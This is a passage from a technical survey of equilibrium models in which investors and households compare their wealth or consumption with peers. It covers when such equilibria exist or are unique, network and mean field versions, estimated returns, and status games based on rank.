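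If λ̄ is below 1, the only solution is the earlier one, π̄ = a/(1 − λ̄). If λ̄ equals 1, π̄ cancels from both sides and the equation reduces to a = 0. If the stock returns more than cash on average, a is positive and no solution exists. If it returns the same as cash on average, a is zero and any π̄ is a solution. All the investors could then hold none of the stock, or $1 million of it each, and none would gain by changing their holding, because each wants only to match the others.

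*Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* requires the average weight to be below 1 for an equilibrium, while Frei and dos Reis require the product of the weights to be below 1. These conditions are equivalent for weights between 0 and 1, because each fails only when every weight is 1. The product also appears in the solution for two investors who compare themselves only with each other. If their weights are λ₁ and λ₂ and both have the Merton portfolio m, the first holds m(1 + λ₁)/(1 − λ₁λ₂).

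An equilibrium is more likely to exist when investors trade separate stocks. Lacker and Zariphopoulou's general condition multiplies each weight λ_i by σ_i²/(σ_i² + ν_i²(1 − λ_i/n)), which is below 1 whenever investor i's stock has individual noise. An equilibrium then exists even if everyone's weight is 1. In a large population of identical investors whose stocks have a correlation of 0.75, each holds four times the Merton portfolio at λ = 1.

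This failure cannot occur among investors with power utility who divide their own wealth by their peers'. The average of λ(1 − δ) replaces λ̄ in their equation and is below 1 because risk tolerance δ is positive. *Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* (2025) studies investors whose preferences evolve with the market rather than being fixed in advance for date T. The number that replaces λ̄ then varies with the date and everyone's wealth. A candidate equilibrium portfolio exists if that number never equals 1, but equilibrium spending is much harder to find.

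### When everyone cares only about the gap

Frei and dos Reis illustrate the failure with two investors who both have λ = 1 and a Merton portfolio of 1. Their best responses are

π₁ = π₂ + 1 and π₂ = π₁ + 1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives π₁ = π₁ + 2, which no number satisfies. If both start at zero and respond in rounds, their holdings rise to 1, then 2, then 3, without end. Each wants its holding to exceed the other's by one unit, and they cannot both succeed. Frei and dos Reis compare them to a hedge fund and another fund that copy each other.

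A single less competitive investor is enough to restore the equilibrium, but the holdings can still be enormous. Espinosa and Touzi take N investors with the same Merton portfolio m, each of whom looks at the average of the other N − 1. One investor has weight λ and all the others have weight 1. Write π₀ for that investor's holding and p for the holding of each of the others. The best responses are

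π₀ = m + λp and p = m + (π₀ + (N − 2)p)/(N − 1)

The second equation simplifies to p = π₀ + (N − 1)m. Substituting this into the first gives

π₀ = m × (1 + λ(N − 1))/(1 − λ)

The table shows the holdings as multiples of m, first for the investor with weight λ and then for each of the others.

| Number of investors | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 6 | 28 and 30 |
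| 11 | 1 and 11 | 12 and 22 | 100 and 110 |
| 101 | 1 and 101 | 102 and 202 | 910 and 1,010 |

An investor with a moderate weight of 0.5 holds 102 times its normal amount when it has 100 fully competitive peers. In their talk, Espinosa and Touzi called this the impact of surrounding "stupidity". As N grows, the holdings of every investor who compares at all grow without limit. In an infinite population, one investor has no effect on the average weight, so an equilibrium exists only if a positive share of the population has a weight below 1.

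Limits on trading can also prevent the failure. When average returns and volatilities are known in advance, Espinosa and Touzi find an equilibrium even at λ = 1 if no risky portfolio is open to every investor. In their example, each investor may trade all but one of N independent stocks, and the multiplier at λ = 1 is N − 1. Bäuerle and Göll's formulas give an equilibrium at λ = 1 without trading limits, but only because they divide the wealth of n − 1 peers by n. This makes the effective weight (n − 1)/n, and identical investors hold n times the Merton portfolio.

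### Why a shared market has only one equilibrium

The equation for π̄ finds equilibria in which holdings stay constant. It cannot rule out others in which investors change their holdings as news arrives. Frei and dos Reis and Bäuerle and Göll rule these out for investors who can all trade the same assets, using the substitution

Z_i = X_i − λ_iX̄

where X̄ is the average wealth of the others. This is the earlier copying argument written as a formula. Adding λ_i times the others' average portfolio cancels the changes in λ_iX̄, so investor i can choose from the same set of relative results whatever the others do.

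Choosing X_i is therefore equivalent to choosing Z_i in a problem with no peers. If that problem has a single best portfolio z_i, every equilibrium must satisfy

π_i − λ_i × (average holding of the others) = z_i

for every investor at every moment. These are n linear equations in n unknowns, and they have exactly one solution unless all the weights are 1. For example, if two investors have λ = 1/2 and solo portfolios of 4 and 7, then π₁ − π₂/2 = 4 and π₂ − π₁/2 = 7. The only solution is 10 and 12.

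The substitution also shows why two investors with λ = 1 have no equilibrium. Z₁ = X₁ − X₂ is then the negative of Z₂ = X₂ − X₁, but each investor wants a positive holding of the stock in their own Z.

Average returns and volatilities may vary randomly in this proof. Frei and dos Reis also let each investor owe or receive a private payment at date T, provided the payment is bounded. They allow restrictions on trading if everyone faces the same ones and any permitted portfolio can be enlarged, reversed or combined with another. The argument fails if holdings are capped. Suppose the cap is 8 and the others hold 8 each. An investor with λ = 1/2 and a solo portfolio of 6 would need to hold 10, which is above the cap.

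In Bäuerle and Göll's version, the number of equilibria depends on the investors' solo problems. Suppose one investor's solo problem has two optimal portfolios, which can happen when the investor's utility function does not have diminishing returns everywhere. The game then has two equilibria, one for each portfolio.

### A hedge that leaves another investor infinitely badly off

Unequal trading rights can prevent an equilibrium even at moderate weights. Frei and dos Reis construct an example with two investors who have exponential utility and weights of 1/2. The two risky assets move independently and earn no more than cash on average. Investor 1 may hold them only in equal amounts, and investor 2 may hold neither, so investor 2's wealth never changes.

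At date T, investor 1 must settle a claim that depends on the path of the first asset. The claim always lies between −10.9 and 10.9, in units where investor 2's risk tolerance is 1. If investor 1 could trade the first asset alone, it could reproduce the claim exactly, and its trading gains would also be bounded. Because investor 1 must also buy the second asset, it can hedge only part of the risk, and the gains on its best hedge have no upper limit.

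Let M be the gain so far from holding 1/√(T − t) of the first asset at each time t, and let V be the variance this position has built up. Frei and dos Reis set the claim equal to 10.9 × (M − V/2) and fix its value when M − V/2 first reaches 1 or −1. This usually happens early, but in rare cases M − V/2 stays between these limits long enough for V to become very large. M is then very large too, because it must be close to V/2. The claim is still small, but the hedge has made a huge gain because it is proportional to the position that produces M.

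Investor 2 subtracts half of investor 1's wealth from its own, so its loss of utility is proportional to exp(X₁/2). The part of X₁ that comes from the first asset multiplies this loss by about exp(1.36V), while the probability that V reaches a given size falls only in proportion to exp(−1.36V). These two factors cancel, so ever larger values of V add as much to the expected loss as smaller ones, and the total is infinite. Gains and losses on the second asset cannot reduce it, so investor 2's expected utility is minus infinity.

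Investor 1's concern for relative performance does not cause this. Because investor 2's wealth is constant, investor 1 would choose the same hedge even with a weight of zero on that concern. Investor 2 has no other portfolio to switch to, so neither investor could do better by deviating. Frei and dos Reis still conclude that there is no equilibrium, because investor 2's expected utility is not finite. In their extension to markets with more assets that both investors may trade, investor 2 still cannot avoid the infinite loss.

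The paper describes such an investor as ruined and concludes that relative performance concerns may lead a financial system to collapse. The example does not support that conclusion, because investor 2 never loses any money. It loses only utility, because of the tiny chance that its peer becomes immensely rich. The example also requires investor 1 to take positions of unlimited size as date T approaches, which no lender would finance.

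The failure requires both that investors face different trading restrictions and that there is some randomness beyond that of the assets' prices. If there are no private claims and average returns and volatilities are known in advance, an equilibrium exists even when the restrictions differ, as long as the product of the weights is below 1. Frei and dos Reis also prove existence for some markets close to one in which the assets earn no more than cash, but under the strict condition that each investor's claim plus the gains on its Merton portfolio, after a correction for risk, is almost constant.

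### What an approximate equilibrium restores

In an approximate equilibrium, no investor can raise its expected utility by more than a small amount ε by changing its portfolio. Frei and dos Reis show that such an equilibrium exists for every ε above zero if the investors can be ranked so that each is allowed to trade everything the next one can. They prove the same result when ε is a fraction of expected utility instead of an amount.

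In the example, investor 1 follows its best hedge but stops trading once its gains or losses reach a limit. If the limit is high enough, this lowers its expected utility by less than ε. Investor 1's wealth is then bounded, so investor 2's expected utility is finite. With more investors, the construction takes them in order, from the widest trading rights to the narrowest. Each investor can offset the trades of those below it, so only the trades of those above can harm it, and these have already been limited.

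Frei and dos Reis interpret the small sacrifice as solidarity with weaker investors. A legal limit on gains and losses would have the same effect. However, a smaller ε requires a higher limit, and investor 2's expected utility falls towards minus infinity as investor 1's limit rises. The approximate equilibria in this example do not converge to an exact one.

For investors whose trading rights cannot be ranked, Frei and dos Reis propose a weaker concept, the sequentially delayed equilibrium. In each round, every investor chooses a nearly best response to what the others did in the previous round. Such a sequence always exists, but it need not converge. For example, the moves of the two investors with λ = 1 from 1 to 2 to 3 form a sequentially delayed equilibrium.

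### Random interest rates

Wang, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Competitive optimal portfolio selection in a non-Markovian financial market*, let the interest rate and the stock's average return and volatility vary randomly. Their investors have exponential utility, subtract the average wealth and all trade one stock. The average holding π̄ again satisfies an equation with the term λ̄π̄ on the right. There is exactly one equilibrium if λ̄ is below 1, and there are either none or infinitely many if λ̄ is 1.

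There are infinitely many when the term corresponding to a is zero. This requires the following quantity to be a constant, known from the start:

∫(r + ρ²/2)dt + ∫ρ dW

where r is the interest rate, ρ is the stock's extra return divided by its volatility, and W is the random shock to the stock. This is the growth in log wealth of an investor with logarithmic utility. If it is constant, that investor's portfolio has a certain value at date T even though it contains stock, because changes in the interest rate exactly offset the gains and losses on the stock. A risk-averse investor then gains nothing by taking risk over the whole period, just as when the stock returns no more than cash in the simpler game.

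In these equilibria, one investor can hold any amount of stock. Each of the others holds the same amount plus ρ/σ times the gap between its own wealth and that investor's. The gap then grows like the logarithmic investor's wealth, so every investor's final lead or shortfall is certain.

Such an exact offset would be very unlikely in a real market. Wang and colleagues also show that it cannot occur if the future path of the interest rate is known and the stock carries any reward for risk. When the average weight is below 1, the equilibrium is unique even if interest rates are random.

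Random interest rates change the form of the equilibrium. With a known rate, the amount each investor holds in stock does not depend on the investor's wealth. With a random rate, each investor also uses the stock to turn current wealth into a fixed sum at date T, as a bond maturing on that date would, and a richer investor needs a larger position to do this. For power utility and ratio comparison, Wang and colleagues find an equilibrium but do not prove it is unique.

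### What "unique" covers

A proof of uniqueness applies only to the strategies it considers. The table compares the main results for investors.

| Source | Game | Strategies among which the equilibrium is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Lacker and Zariphopoulou | Separate stocks, constant market parameters | Constant holdings |
| Frei and dos Reis; Bäuerle and Göll | Same assets for everyone, additive comparison | All admissible plans |
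| Wang and colleagues | One stock, random interest rate, additive comparison, λ̄ < 1 | All admissible plans, including ones that depend on wealth |
| *Mean Field Portfolio Games* | Separate stocks, ratio comparison, parameters known in advance | Bounded plans, including random ones |

In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's equilibrium, no investor can gain by switching to another plan, even one that varies over time. Their uniqueness result, however, does not cover equilibria in which several investors follow time-varying plans. They noted that their argument could be extended to holdings that change with the date but not with wealth, and left the other cases open.

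The definition of an "admissible" strategy also differs from one proof to another. Some restriction is needed because an investor with unlimited credit could keep doubling its bets until it won. A wider class of strategies contains more possible equilibria, but it also gives each investor more ways to deviate, so uniqueness in one class does not guarantee uniqueness in a wider or narrower one.

Most proofs for random markets translate the game into a backward stochastic differential equation, which starts from a condition at date T and works back to the present. If equilibria and solutions correspond one to one, studying the equation can settle whether the equilibrium is unique. Fu and Horst point out that this correspondence is often assumed without proof. They prove it for very large populations with Epstein–Zin utility, where the conditions that usually guarantee uniqueness in mean field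 games do not hold. *Competitive optimal portfolio selection under mean-variance criterion* (2025) establishes a similar correspondence for investors who weigh the mean of their result against its variance, and obtains a unique equilibrium in special cases.

For separate stocks with randomly varying parameters, it is harder to prove that an equilibrium exists than that it is unique. Fu and Horst show that there is at most one equilibrium in the class they study, but their existence proof covers only parameters known in advance. *Mean Field Portfolio Games* proves existence with random parameters when λ, the weight on comparison, is small, and approximates the equilibrium by a power series in λ whose terms come from the problem without comparison. Neither proof covers existence when the parameters are random and λ is large.

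Equilibria also differ in how investors respond when one of them deviates. In an open-loop equilibrium, each investor follows a plan that depends only on the market's random shocks, so the others keep to their plans if one investor changes its portfolio. In a closed-loop equilibrium, investors follow rules that may depend on everyone's current wealth, so a deviation that changes one investor's wealth can change what the others hold later. Lacker and Zariphopoulou note that the two concepts coincide when holdings are constant, because a constant rule does not respond to anything.

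In a shared market, the distinction between open-loop plans and feedback rules should not matter much. An investor who knows the others' rules and sees their wealth can work out what they hold and add λ times the average to its own portfolio, so the substitution still works if the resulting equations for wealth have a solution. In an infinite population, one investor's deviation does not change the average to which the others respond. A small group whose members trade different stocks is harder to analyze. Lacker and Zariphopoulou left open whether such a group can have further equilibria in feedback rules, and the uniqueness theorem in *Mean Field Portfolio Games* does not answer this because it concerns open-loop plans.

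### Several equilibria in status games

Outside portfolio choice, comparison can produce several equilibria at weights well below 1. The households in the earlier example earn $20 an hour and have utility ln(c − λc̄) − h. Suppose employers now offer only jobs of 1,000 or 2,000 hours a year, so a household consumes either $20,000 or $40,000. The table shows a household's utility at λ = 0.3, with consumption in thousands of dollars.

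| What the others consume | Utility from 1,000 hours | Utility from 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| $40,000 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

A household does best to work 1,000 hours if everyone else does, and 2,000 hours if everyone else works 2,000. Both outcomes are equilibria, although every household is better off when all work 1,000 hours. In a third equilibrium, 39% of households work 2,000 hours and each household is indifferent between 1,000 and 2,000 hours. This equilibrium is fragile because if slightly more households work 2,000 hours, the rest want to do the same.

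This example is a supermodular game, in which higher choices by others make a higher choice more attractive. Comparison creates this property when it passes the cross-derivative test. The possible combinations of choices form a lattice: any two combinations have a lowest one above both and a highest one below both. Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a smallest and a largest equilibrium. When households respond to one another in rounds, their hours rise to the smallest equilibrium if all start with short hours and fall to the largest if all start with long hours.

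The smallest and largest equilibria can be the same. When households in the example can choose any number of hours, their best response rises by only λ dollars for each dollar of average consumption. At λ = 0.3, the single equilibrium is about $28,600. There can be several equilibria only if the best response somewhere rises faster than the average. With only two jobs on offer, the best response jumps by $20,000 when average consumption passes $27,900.

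Portfolio games are not supermodular in general, as Fu and Horst note of theirs, so the lattice argument does not apply. With ratio comparison, for example, investors with a risk tolerance above 1 hold less stock when their peers hold more.

In a status game with several equilibria, a small change in λ can have a large effect. In the example with two jobs, the short-hours and long-hours equilibria both exist when λ is between 0.21 and 0.42. If a society with short hours slowly becomes more competitive, nothing changes until λ passes 0.42. The short-hours equilibrium then disappears, and everyone's working hours double. If λ later falls back to 0.3, hours stay long, because the long-hours equilibrium remains until λ drops below 0.21.

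## Large populations, comparison networks and unknown returns

The portfolio games so far have short solutions because they assume that investors compare themselves with one average, know how much stocks return on average, and mostly have exponential or power utility. In a finite group with other utility functions, an investor's best holding can depend on everyone's current wealth. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2024), in *Mean field games with unbounded controlled common noise in portfolio management*, consider the resulting equations intractable and study an infinite population instead, where each investor only has to predict how the peer average will move.

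### One investor against the crowd

Solving such a mean field game takes three steps. The first is to guess how the peer average will move. Only common shocks move the average of a large population, so the guess must specify the average for every possible path of these shocks. The second step is to find one investor's best portfolio, taking the guess as given because no single investor can change the average. The third is to average that portfolio over the population for each path of the common shocks and require the result to match the guess. Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan (2026), in *Mean field games with terminal state constraints*, call the last two steps the optimality condition and the consistency condition.

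For identical investors with exponential utility and separate stocks, this means guessing an average holding q and setting the best response given earlier equal to it. If common noise contributes a variance of σ² and individual noise ν², the result is

q = δμ/((1 − λ)σ² + ν²)

In a group of n investors whose average includes everyone, the equilibrium holding is

π = δμ/((1 − λ)σ² + (1 − λ/n)ν²)

The two formulas differ only in the term λ/n. It appears because an investor's own wealth makes up 1/n of the average, so the comparison removes a little of the investor's individual risk. The table shows the equilibrium holding as a multiple of the Merton portfolio when the stocks have a correlation of 0.5.

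| Number of investors | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 3.08 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| Infinite | 1.33 | 1.82 |

The infinite game is a good guide to a hundred funds but a poor one to two strongly competing managers.

When everyone trades the same stock, the two games are even closer. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou prove that with additive comparison, an investor's expected utility is the same in a finite group as in the mean field formula, for a wide class of utility functions. It equals the expected utility of an investor who makes no comparison and whose wealth is lower by λ times the peers' current average wealth. Holdings in the two games differ by an amount that shrinks like 1/(N − 1). Suppose λ = 0.5, one investor has a Merton portfolio of 5 and the group's average Merton portfolio is 6. If the peer average leaves out the investor's own wealth, the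 investor holds 11.05 in a group of ten, 11.005 in a group of a hundred and 11 in an infinite population.

### Other utility functions

*On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* gives the equilibrium in an infinite population with additive comparison and a general utility function. Each investor's wealth is

X = Z + λ/(1 − λ) × Z̄

Here Z is the optimal wealth of a single investor who does not compare their wealth with others' and who starts with their own initial wealth minus λ times the average initial wealth. Z̄ is the population mean of Z.

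By the earlier copying argument, each investor's final wealth is X = Z + λX̄. Averaging over the population gives X̄ = Z̄/(1 − λ), and substituting this into the first equation gives the formula.

The formula also shows when comparison raises risk-taking. Suppose all investors have the same utility function and the same wealth x, and let a(x) be the amount of stock that an investor with wealth x would hold without comparison. In equilibrium each holds

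a((1 − λ)x)/(1 − λ)

This is more than a(x) if investors on their own would put a smaller share of their wealth into stock as they got richer. The earlier results are special cases, with a(x) constant for exponential utility and proportional to x for power utility.

The SAHARA utility functions lie between these two cases. Their risk tolerance in dollars at wealth x is √(αx² + β), so investors with these functions behave almost like investors with exponential utility when their wealth is near zero and almost like investors with power utility when they are rich. Shortly before date T, with λ = 0.5, comparison doubles their holdings at zero wealth, raises them by 58% when αx² equals β, and hardly changes them at very high wealth.

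Comparison can also reduce risk-taking. Suppose each investor has $100,000, must keep its relative wealth X − λX̄ above $20,000, and puts 62.5% of any relative wealth above this minimum into stock. Without comparison, it holds $50,000 of stock. At λ = 0.5, it spends $50,000 on a copy of half the average portfolio, which leaves $30,000 above the minimum. Its equilibrium stock holding falls to $37,500, half of which is in the copy.

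Souganidis and Zariphopoulou also replace λX̄ with a curved function F(X̄). With exponential utility, the multiplier close to date T is then 1/(1 − F′), where F′ is the slope of F at the current average. If investors ignore the average when it is low and give it a weight of one half when it is high, they hold twice as much of the same stock in a rich population as in a poor one.

### Who watches whom

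A fund manager may watch three close rivals and ignore the rest of the industry. Let G_ij be the share of investor i's attention that goes to investor j, so that each investor's shares add up to 1 and G_ii = 0. If everyone trades one stock and has exponential utility, the best response is

π_i = b_i + λ_i × (G_i1π_1 + … + G_inπ_n)

where b_i is the Merton portfolio. In matrix form, with Λ holding the comparison weights on its diagonal, the equilibrium solves

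(I − ΛG)π = b

The solution is the sum b + ΛGb + (ΛG)²b + …, provided that this sum converges. The second term is the effect of the people an investor watches, the third is the effect of the people those people watch, and so on. For weights between 0 and 1, there is exactly one solution if every investor with λ = 1 watches someone with a lower weight, directly or through a chain of others. Otherwise the matrix I − ΛG has no inverse. When everybody watches everybody, one investor with a weight below 1 is therefore enough to guarantee a solution. But if two funds with λ = 1 watch only each other and the stock returns more than cash, there is no equilibrium, whatever the other investors' weights are.

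Now suppose that investors B and C both watch only A, and that A divides its attention equally between them. All three have λ = 0.5. The system is

π_A − π_B/4 − π_C/4 = b_A

π_B − π_A/2 = b_B

π_C − π_A/2 = b_C

so π_A = (4b_A + b_B + b_C)/3. The table shows what happens when one investor becomes more tolerant of risk.

| Merton portfolios of A, B, C | A holds | B holds | C holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
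| 6, 6, 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 12, 6, 6 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 52 |
| 6, 12, 6 | 14 | 19 | 13 | 46 |

When the three investors are identical, each holds 12, as they would if they all watched one another. When they differ, the network affects their holdings. Adding 6 to A's Merton portfolio raises the total by 16, while adding 6 to B's raises it by 10. If all three watched one another equally, either change would raise the total by 12.

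The effect of one fund no longer comparing itself with others also depends on which fund it is. With Merton portfolios of 6, the total falls from 36 to 24 if A stops comparing, but only to 27.4 if B does. A regulator who wanted to limit risk-taking would therefore need to know which funds the others compare themselves with.

In *Keeping Up with the Neighbors* (2010), Christian Ghiglino and Sanjeev Goyal studied consumers who trade in markets and care about what their neighbours in a comparison network consume. Equilibrium prices and consumption depend on the network only through each person's centrality, which adds up the paths that connect the person to others and gives less weight to longer ones.

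In a small example, three consumers, A, B and C, have $100 each, and a shop has 30 units of a visible good. Each consumer has utility ln x + ln(y − ½ × the neighbours' total y), where x is money left over and y is the amount of the good. Without comparison, the price is $5 and everyone buys 10 units. If A is a neighbour of both B and C, who are not neighbours of each other, the price rises to $7.62. A then buys 11.25 units, and B and C buy 9.4 each. Because supply is fixed, comparison raises the price rather than total consumption, and shifts goods towards A, who has the most neighbours.

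### Networks with very many investors

The limit of a large, dense network is a graphon, a function G(u, v) that gives the strength with which an investor at position u watches one at position v. Positions run from 0 to 1. The sum in the best response becomes an integral:

π(u) = b(u) + λ ∫ G(u, v)π(v) dv

In the simplest case, half the population is bold, with Merton portfolios of 10, and the other half is cautious, with Merton portfolios of 2. With λ = 0.5, the bold hold 16 and the cautious 8 if everyone divides their attention equally between the halves. If everyone gives 90% of their attention to their own half, the bold hold 18.7 and the cautious 5.3. The average stays at 12, but the gap between the halves grows from 8 to 13.3.

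Laurière, Tangpi and Zhou (2024), in *A Deep Learning Method for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria*, study a graphon game for hedge funds, which mostly compete with funds of a similar size or in similar assets. Each investor has exponential utility and trades its own stocks, whose shocks are independent of those to other investors' stocks. In the infinite game, the average each investor compares itself with is therefore a fixed number, so the network doesn't affect what anyone holds.

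The network does affect how well off investors are. Investors with δ = $4,000, facing stocks that return 5% with a standard deviation of 20%, each hold $5,000 of stock. They expect to gain $250 a year, which is worth $125 after allowing for risk. Laurière and colleagues divide the wealth of the watched peers by the size of the whole population, so watching more people strengthens the comparison. When the comparison is at full strength, an investor who watches a tenth of the population loses $25 a year from the peers' gains. One who watches half of it loses $125, the entire risk-adjusted benefit of investing.

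Under certain conditions on the network and the market, any equilibrium of the finite game approaches an equilibrium of the graphon game as the population grows. When an equilibrium has no explicit formula, Laurière and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the starting value and the risk term of a backward equation, adjusting them until simulated paths satisfy the condition at date T. In a test against a known solution, the relative error was around 10⁻⁷ percent.

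### Returns that investors must estimate

Investors see prices but not the average return behind them. *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* assumes that they all start with the same beliefs about this return and update them as prices move. With exponential utility, additive comparison raises each investor's risky holdings by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), the same as before.

The solo holding, however, is smaller. A run of bad returns costs the investor money and also lowers its estimate of future returns, which makes the stock riskier over a long period. The paper assumes that the unknown return lies between two positive limits. The same equations have a simple solution if beliefs instead follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. With T years to go, the solo holding is

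δm/(σ² + s²T)

Suppose m = 5%, σ = 20% and T = 10, and an investor with δ = $4,000 estimates the return from 16 years of data, giving a standard error of s = 5%. Without comparison, the investor holds $3,077 of stock, compared with $5,000 if the return were known to be 5%. At λ = 0.5 these amounts double to $6,154 and $10,000. Uncertainty therefore reduces the extra holding due to comparison from $5,000 to $3,077, although the multiplier is still 2.

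When investors disagree about a stock's return, comparison leads even the sceptics to buy it. Suppose half the investors are certain that the stock returns 10% more than cash, and the other half are certain that it returns the same as cash. Without comparison, the optimists hold $10,000 of the stock and the sceptics hold none. At λ = 0.5, if investors can see the average holding, the optimists hold $15,000 and the sceptics $5,000. The sceptics expect no reward for this risk and take it only to keep up if the optimists are right.

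### Planning for the worst case

In Du and colleagues' model, investors know only the ranges in which returns and risks lie, and they judge their plans by the least favourable values in those ranges. When everyone trades one stock, these values are the lowest average return and the highest volatility, however much weight investors give to comparison with others.

If the return lies between 3% and 7% and the standard deviation between 15% and 25%, an investor with δ = $4,000 plans for the worst case, 3% and 25%. The investor holds $1,920 in the risky asset without comparison and $3,840 at λ = 0.5. Planning for the worst case again reduces the Merton portfolio, and comparison then multiplies the reduced amount.

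With several stocks, strong comparison can change which case is worst. Suppose a common shock of one standard deviation moves the peers' average wealth by 10, and λ = 0.9, so the amount an investor subtracts from its own wealth moves by 9. The investor holds 6 of its own stock, whose sensitivity to the common shock (its common volatility) lies between 0.5 and 1. At a sensitivity of 1, the shock moves the investor's own wealth by 6 and its relative wealth by 3 in the opposite direction. At 0.5, its own wealth moves by only 3, so its relative wealth moves by 6. The low common volatility is now the worse case, because the investor's wealth moves less with its peers' wealth.

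This requires an investor whose exposure to common shocks is less than λ times the average, so it cannot happen in a large population where all stocks and investors are alike. The equilibrium is also limited because Du and colleagues keep the worst case fixed when they check whether an investor would gain by deviating, although a different portfolio might have a different worst case.

### Preferences without an end date

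All these investors care about wealth at a date T that they share and know from the start. In *Competition in fund management and forward relative performance criteria*, Anthropelos, Geng and Zariphopoulou (2020) object that managers do not stop investing on a set date, and that nobody can choose a correct market model or know a rival's strategy for years ahead. They instead use forward criteria, in which a manager starts from today's preferences, and these evolve with the market so that the best strategy keeps the expected score constant and no other strategy can raise it.

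For power utility and ratio comparison, the score is

A × (X/X̄^λ)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where the factor A changes over time. If A moves smoothly, without random shocks of its own, it multiplies the score of every portfolio by the same amount over the next instant and does not affect the choice. The best response for a shared stock is then the familiar δμ/σ² + λ(1 − δ)π̄, with the current values of μ and σ. Comparison still raises risk-taking when δ is below 1 and lowers it when δ is above 1, for the same reason as with a fixed end date. Anthropelos and colleagues likewise find that the strategies for power utility resemble the classical ones, even though market conditions can now vary randomly.

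dos Reis and Platonov (2022), in *Forward utility and market adjustments in relative investment-consumption games of many players*, extend the approach to many managers who also compare their consumption. They obtain a whole family of solutions, indexed by a number κ that all managers share. Without competition, the willingness to shift spending between dates is κδ instead of δ, so it no longer depends on risk tolerance alone. This separates the two attitudes much as Epstein–Zin utility does.

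*Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* lets A respond to random shocks. If A has a volatility of z and moves with a shared stock, the best response becomes

π = δ(μ + σz)/σ² + λ(1 − δ)π̄

An investor with a positive z cares more about money when the stock has risen, and so holds more of the stock. The paper suggests choosing this volatility to fit a portfolio an investor already holds.

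That flexibility makes comparison even harder to detect. With δ = 0.5, identical investors hold the same share of their wealth, 83%, in the usual stock whether they have λ = 0.5 and z = 0 or λ = 0 and z = 1/12.

### Mean and variance

Many practitioners weigh a result's mean against its variance. In *Competitive optimal portfolio selection under mean-variance criterion*, each investor maximises the mean of its relative wealth minus γ/2 times the variance. Because the same shocks drive all stocks, each investor can completely offset the risk in the others' wealth by adding λ times their average exposure to its own. For identical investors, this again multiplies the solo holding by 1/(1 − λ).

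The solo holding behaves differently from the Merton portfolio. If cash pays no interest and returns and risks are constant, it is

(μ/σ²) × (target − current relative wealth)

where the target is the initial relative wealth plus exp(μ²T/σ²)/γ. An investor who is ahead of plan sells stock, and one who is behind buys more. With 1/γ = $4,000, T = 10 and the usual stock, the solo holding starts at $9,341 and falls over the ten years to an average of $5,000. At λ = 0.5, comparison doubles these amounts.

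These investors commit to the plan at the start. If they maximised the same criterion again later, they would choose a different plan. If everyone has λ = 1 and the market's parameters are known in advance and the same for all stocks, the game has no equilibrium, just as under exponential utility.

### A floor under final wealth

Campi and colleagues require each investor's final wealth to stay above a fixed floor. Their investors maximise the expected value of

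X − (γ/2)(X − λX̄)²

Completing the square shows that each investor wants X to be as close as possible to a target of 1/γ + λX̄. If there is no floor, cash earns no interest and each investor trades a separate stock, an investor holds μ/σ² times the gap between this target and their current wealth. Comparison raises the holding because richer peers raise the target. Unlike under exponential utility, comparison has this effect even if all the stocks are independent.

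In the simulations, everyone starts with 5, the floor is 4.5, and the stock returns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20%. Campi and colleagues report that stronger comparison leads to more aggressive investment, but their formulas for the game without the floor give a less simple picture. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the target is only 3.1, well below what the investors already have, so they reduce their wealth by shorting a stock they expect to rise, with a short position worth 93% of their wealth. At λ = 0.75 the target is 5.9 and they hold 45% of their wealth in the stock, which raises the share invested but roughly halves the amount at risk.

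The same problem remains with the floor. In three of the four simulated cases with separate stocks, average final wealth is between 4.71 and 4.81, less than the investors started with. A criterion that penalises wealth above a target is therefore a poor test of whether competition makes investors bolder.

An investor close to the floor must cut its position, whether long or short, because a further loss would breach the floor, and near date T there is little time left to recover. The simulated positions shrink accordingly as date T approaches, and the floor makes the positions of investors with different comparison weights more similar.

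Comparison also has a larger effect in this game when all investors trade the same stock. With γ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and no floor, they initially invest 150% of their wealth in it, compared with 45% when each trades a separate stock.

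## Comparison by rank, and dislike of being behind

The investors and households described so far compare themselves with an average. When the richest person in a town doubles their income, that average rises and everyone else's income falls relative to it, but nobody's place in the order changes. Rank-based status depends only on this order, because it is the share of the population that a person is ahead of. Someone who outspends 60% of the others has a status of 0.6, whether the next person up spends one dollar more or a million dollars more.

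### Spending as a bid for rank

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, study consumers who divide their income between a visible good and everything else, and who care about their rank in spending on the visible good. They solve the game with techniques from auction theory. A simplified version shows the connection. Let the visible good have no use apart from status, and let a consumer with income z who spends x on it have the utility

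(z − x) × F(x)

where F(x) is the share of people who spend less than x. A bidder in a sealed auction with one rival has the same objective: z is the value of the object, x is the bid and F(x) is the chance of winning.

In equilibrium richer consumers spend more, so a person's rank in spending equals their rank in income, G(z). A consumer with income z who copied the spending of people with income t would get (z − x(t))G(t). Copying must not pay, so this expression has to be largest at t = z. Setting its derivative to zero there gives

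x′(z)G(z) + x(z)g(z) = zg(z)

where g is the density of incomes. The left side is the derivative of x(z)G(z). Adding up both sides from the lowest income to z and dividing by G(z) shows that x(z) is the average income of everyone poorer than z.

If incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $100,000, a consumer with $60,000 spends $40,000 on the visible good and has $20,000 left. If everyone halved their visible spending, this consumer would keep the same rank and have $40,000 left. Nobody cuts back alone, because doing so would lower their rank. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) credits this argument to Robert Frank, whose 1985 model of status showed that everyone gains if all cut their spending together and keep their ranks.

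Growth doesn't help these consumers either. If everyone's income rises by $10,000, so does the average income of the people below each consumer, so each consumer spends the whole increase on the visible good. A consumer who stays at $60,000 while the others get the increase is worse off, with a lower rank and only $15,000 left.

### Why the poor can lose from equality

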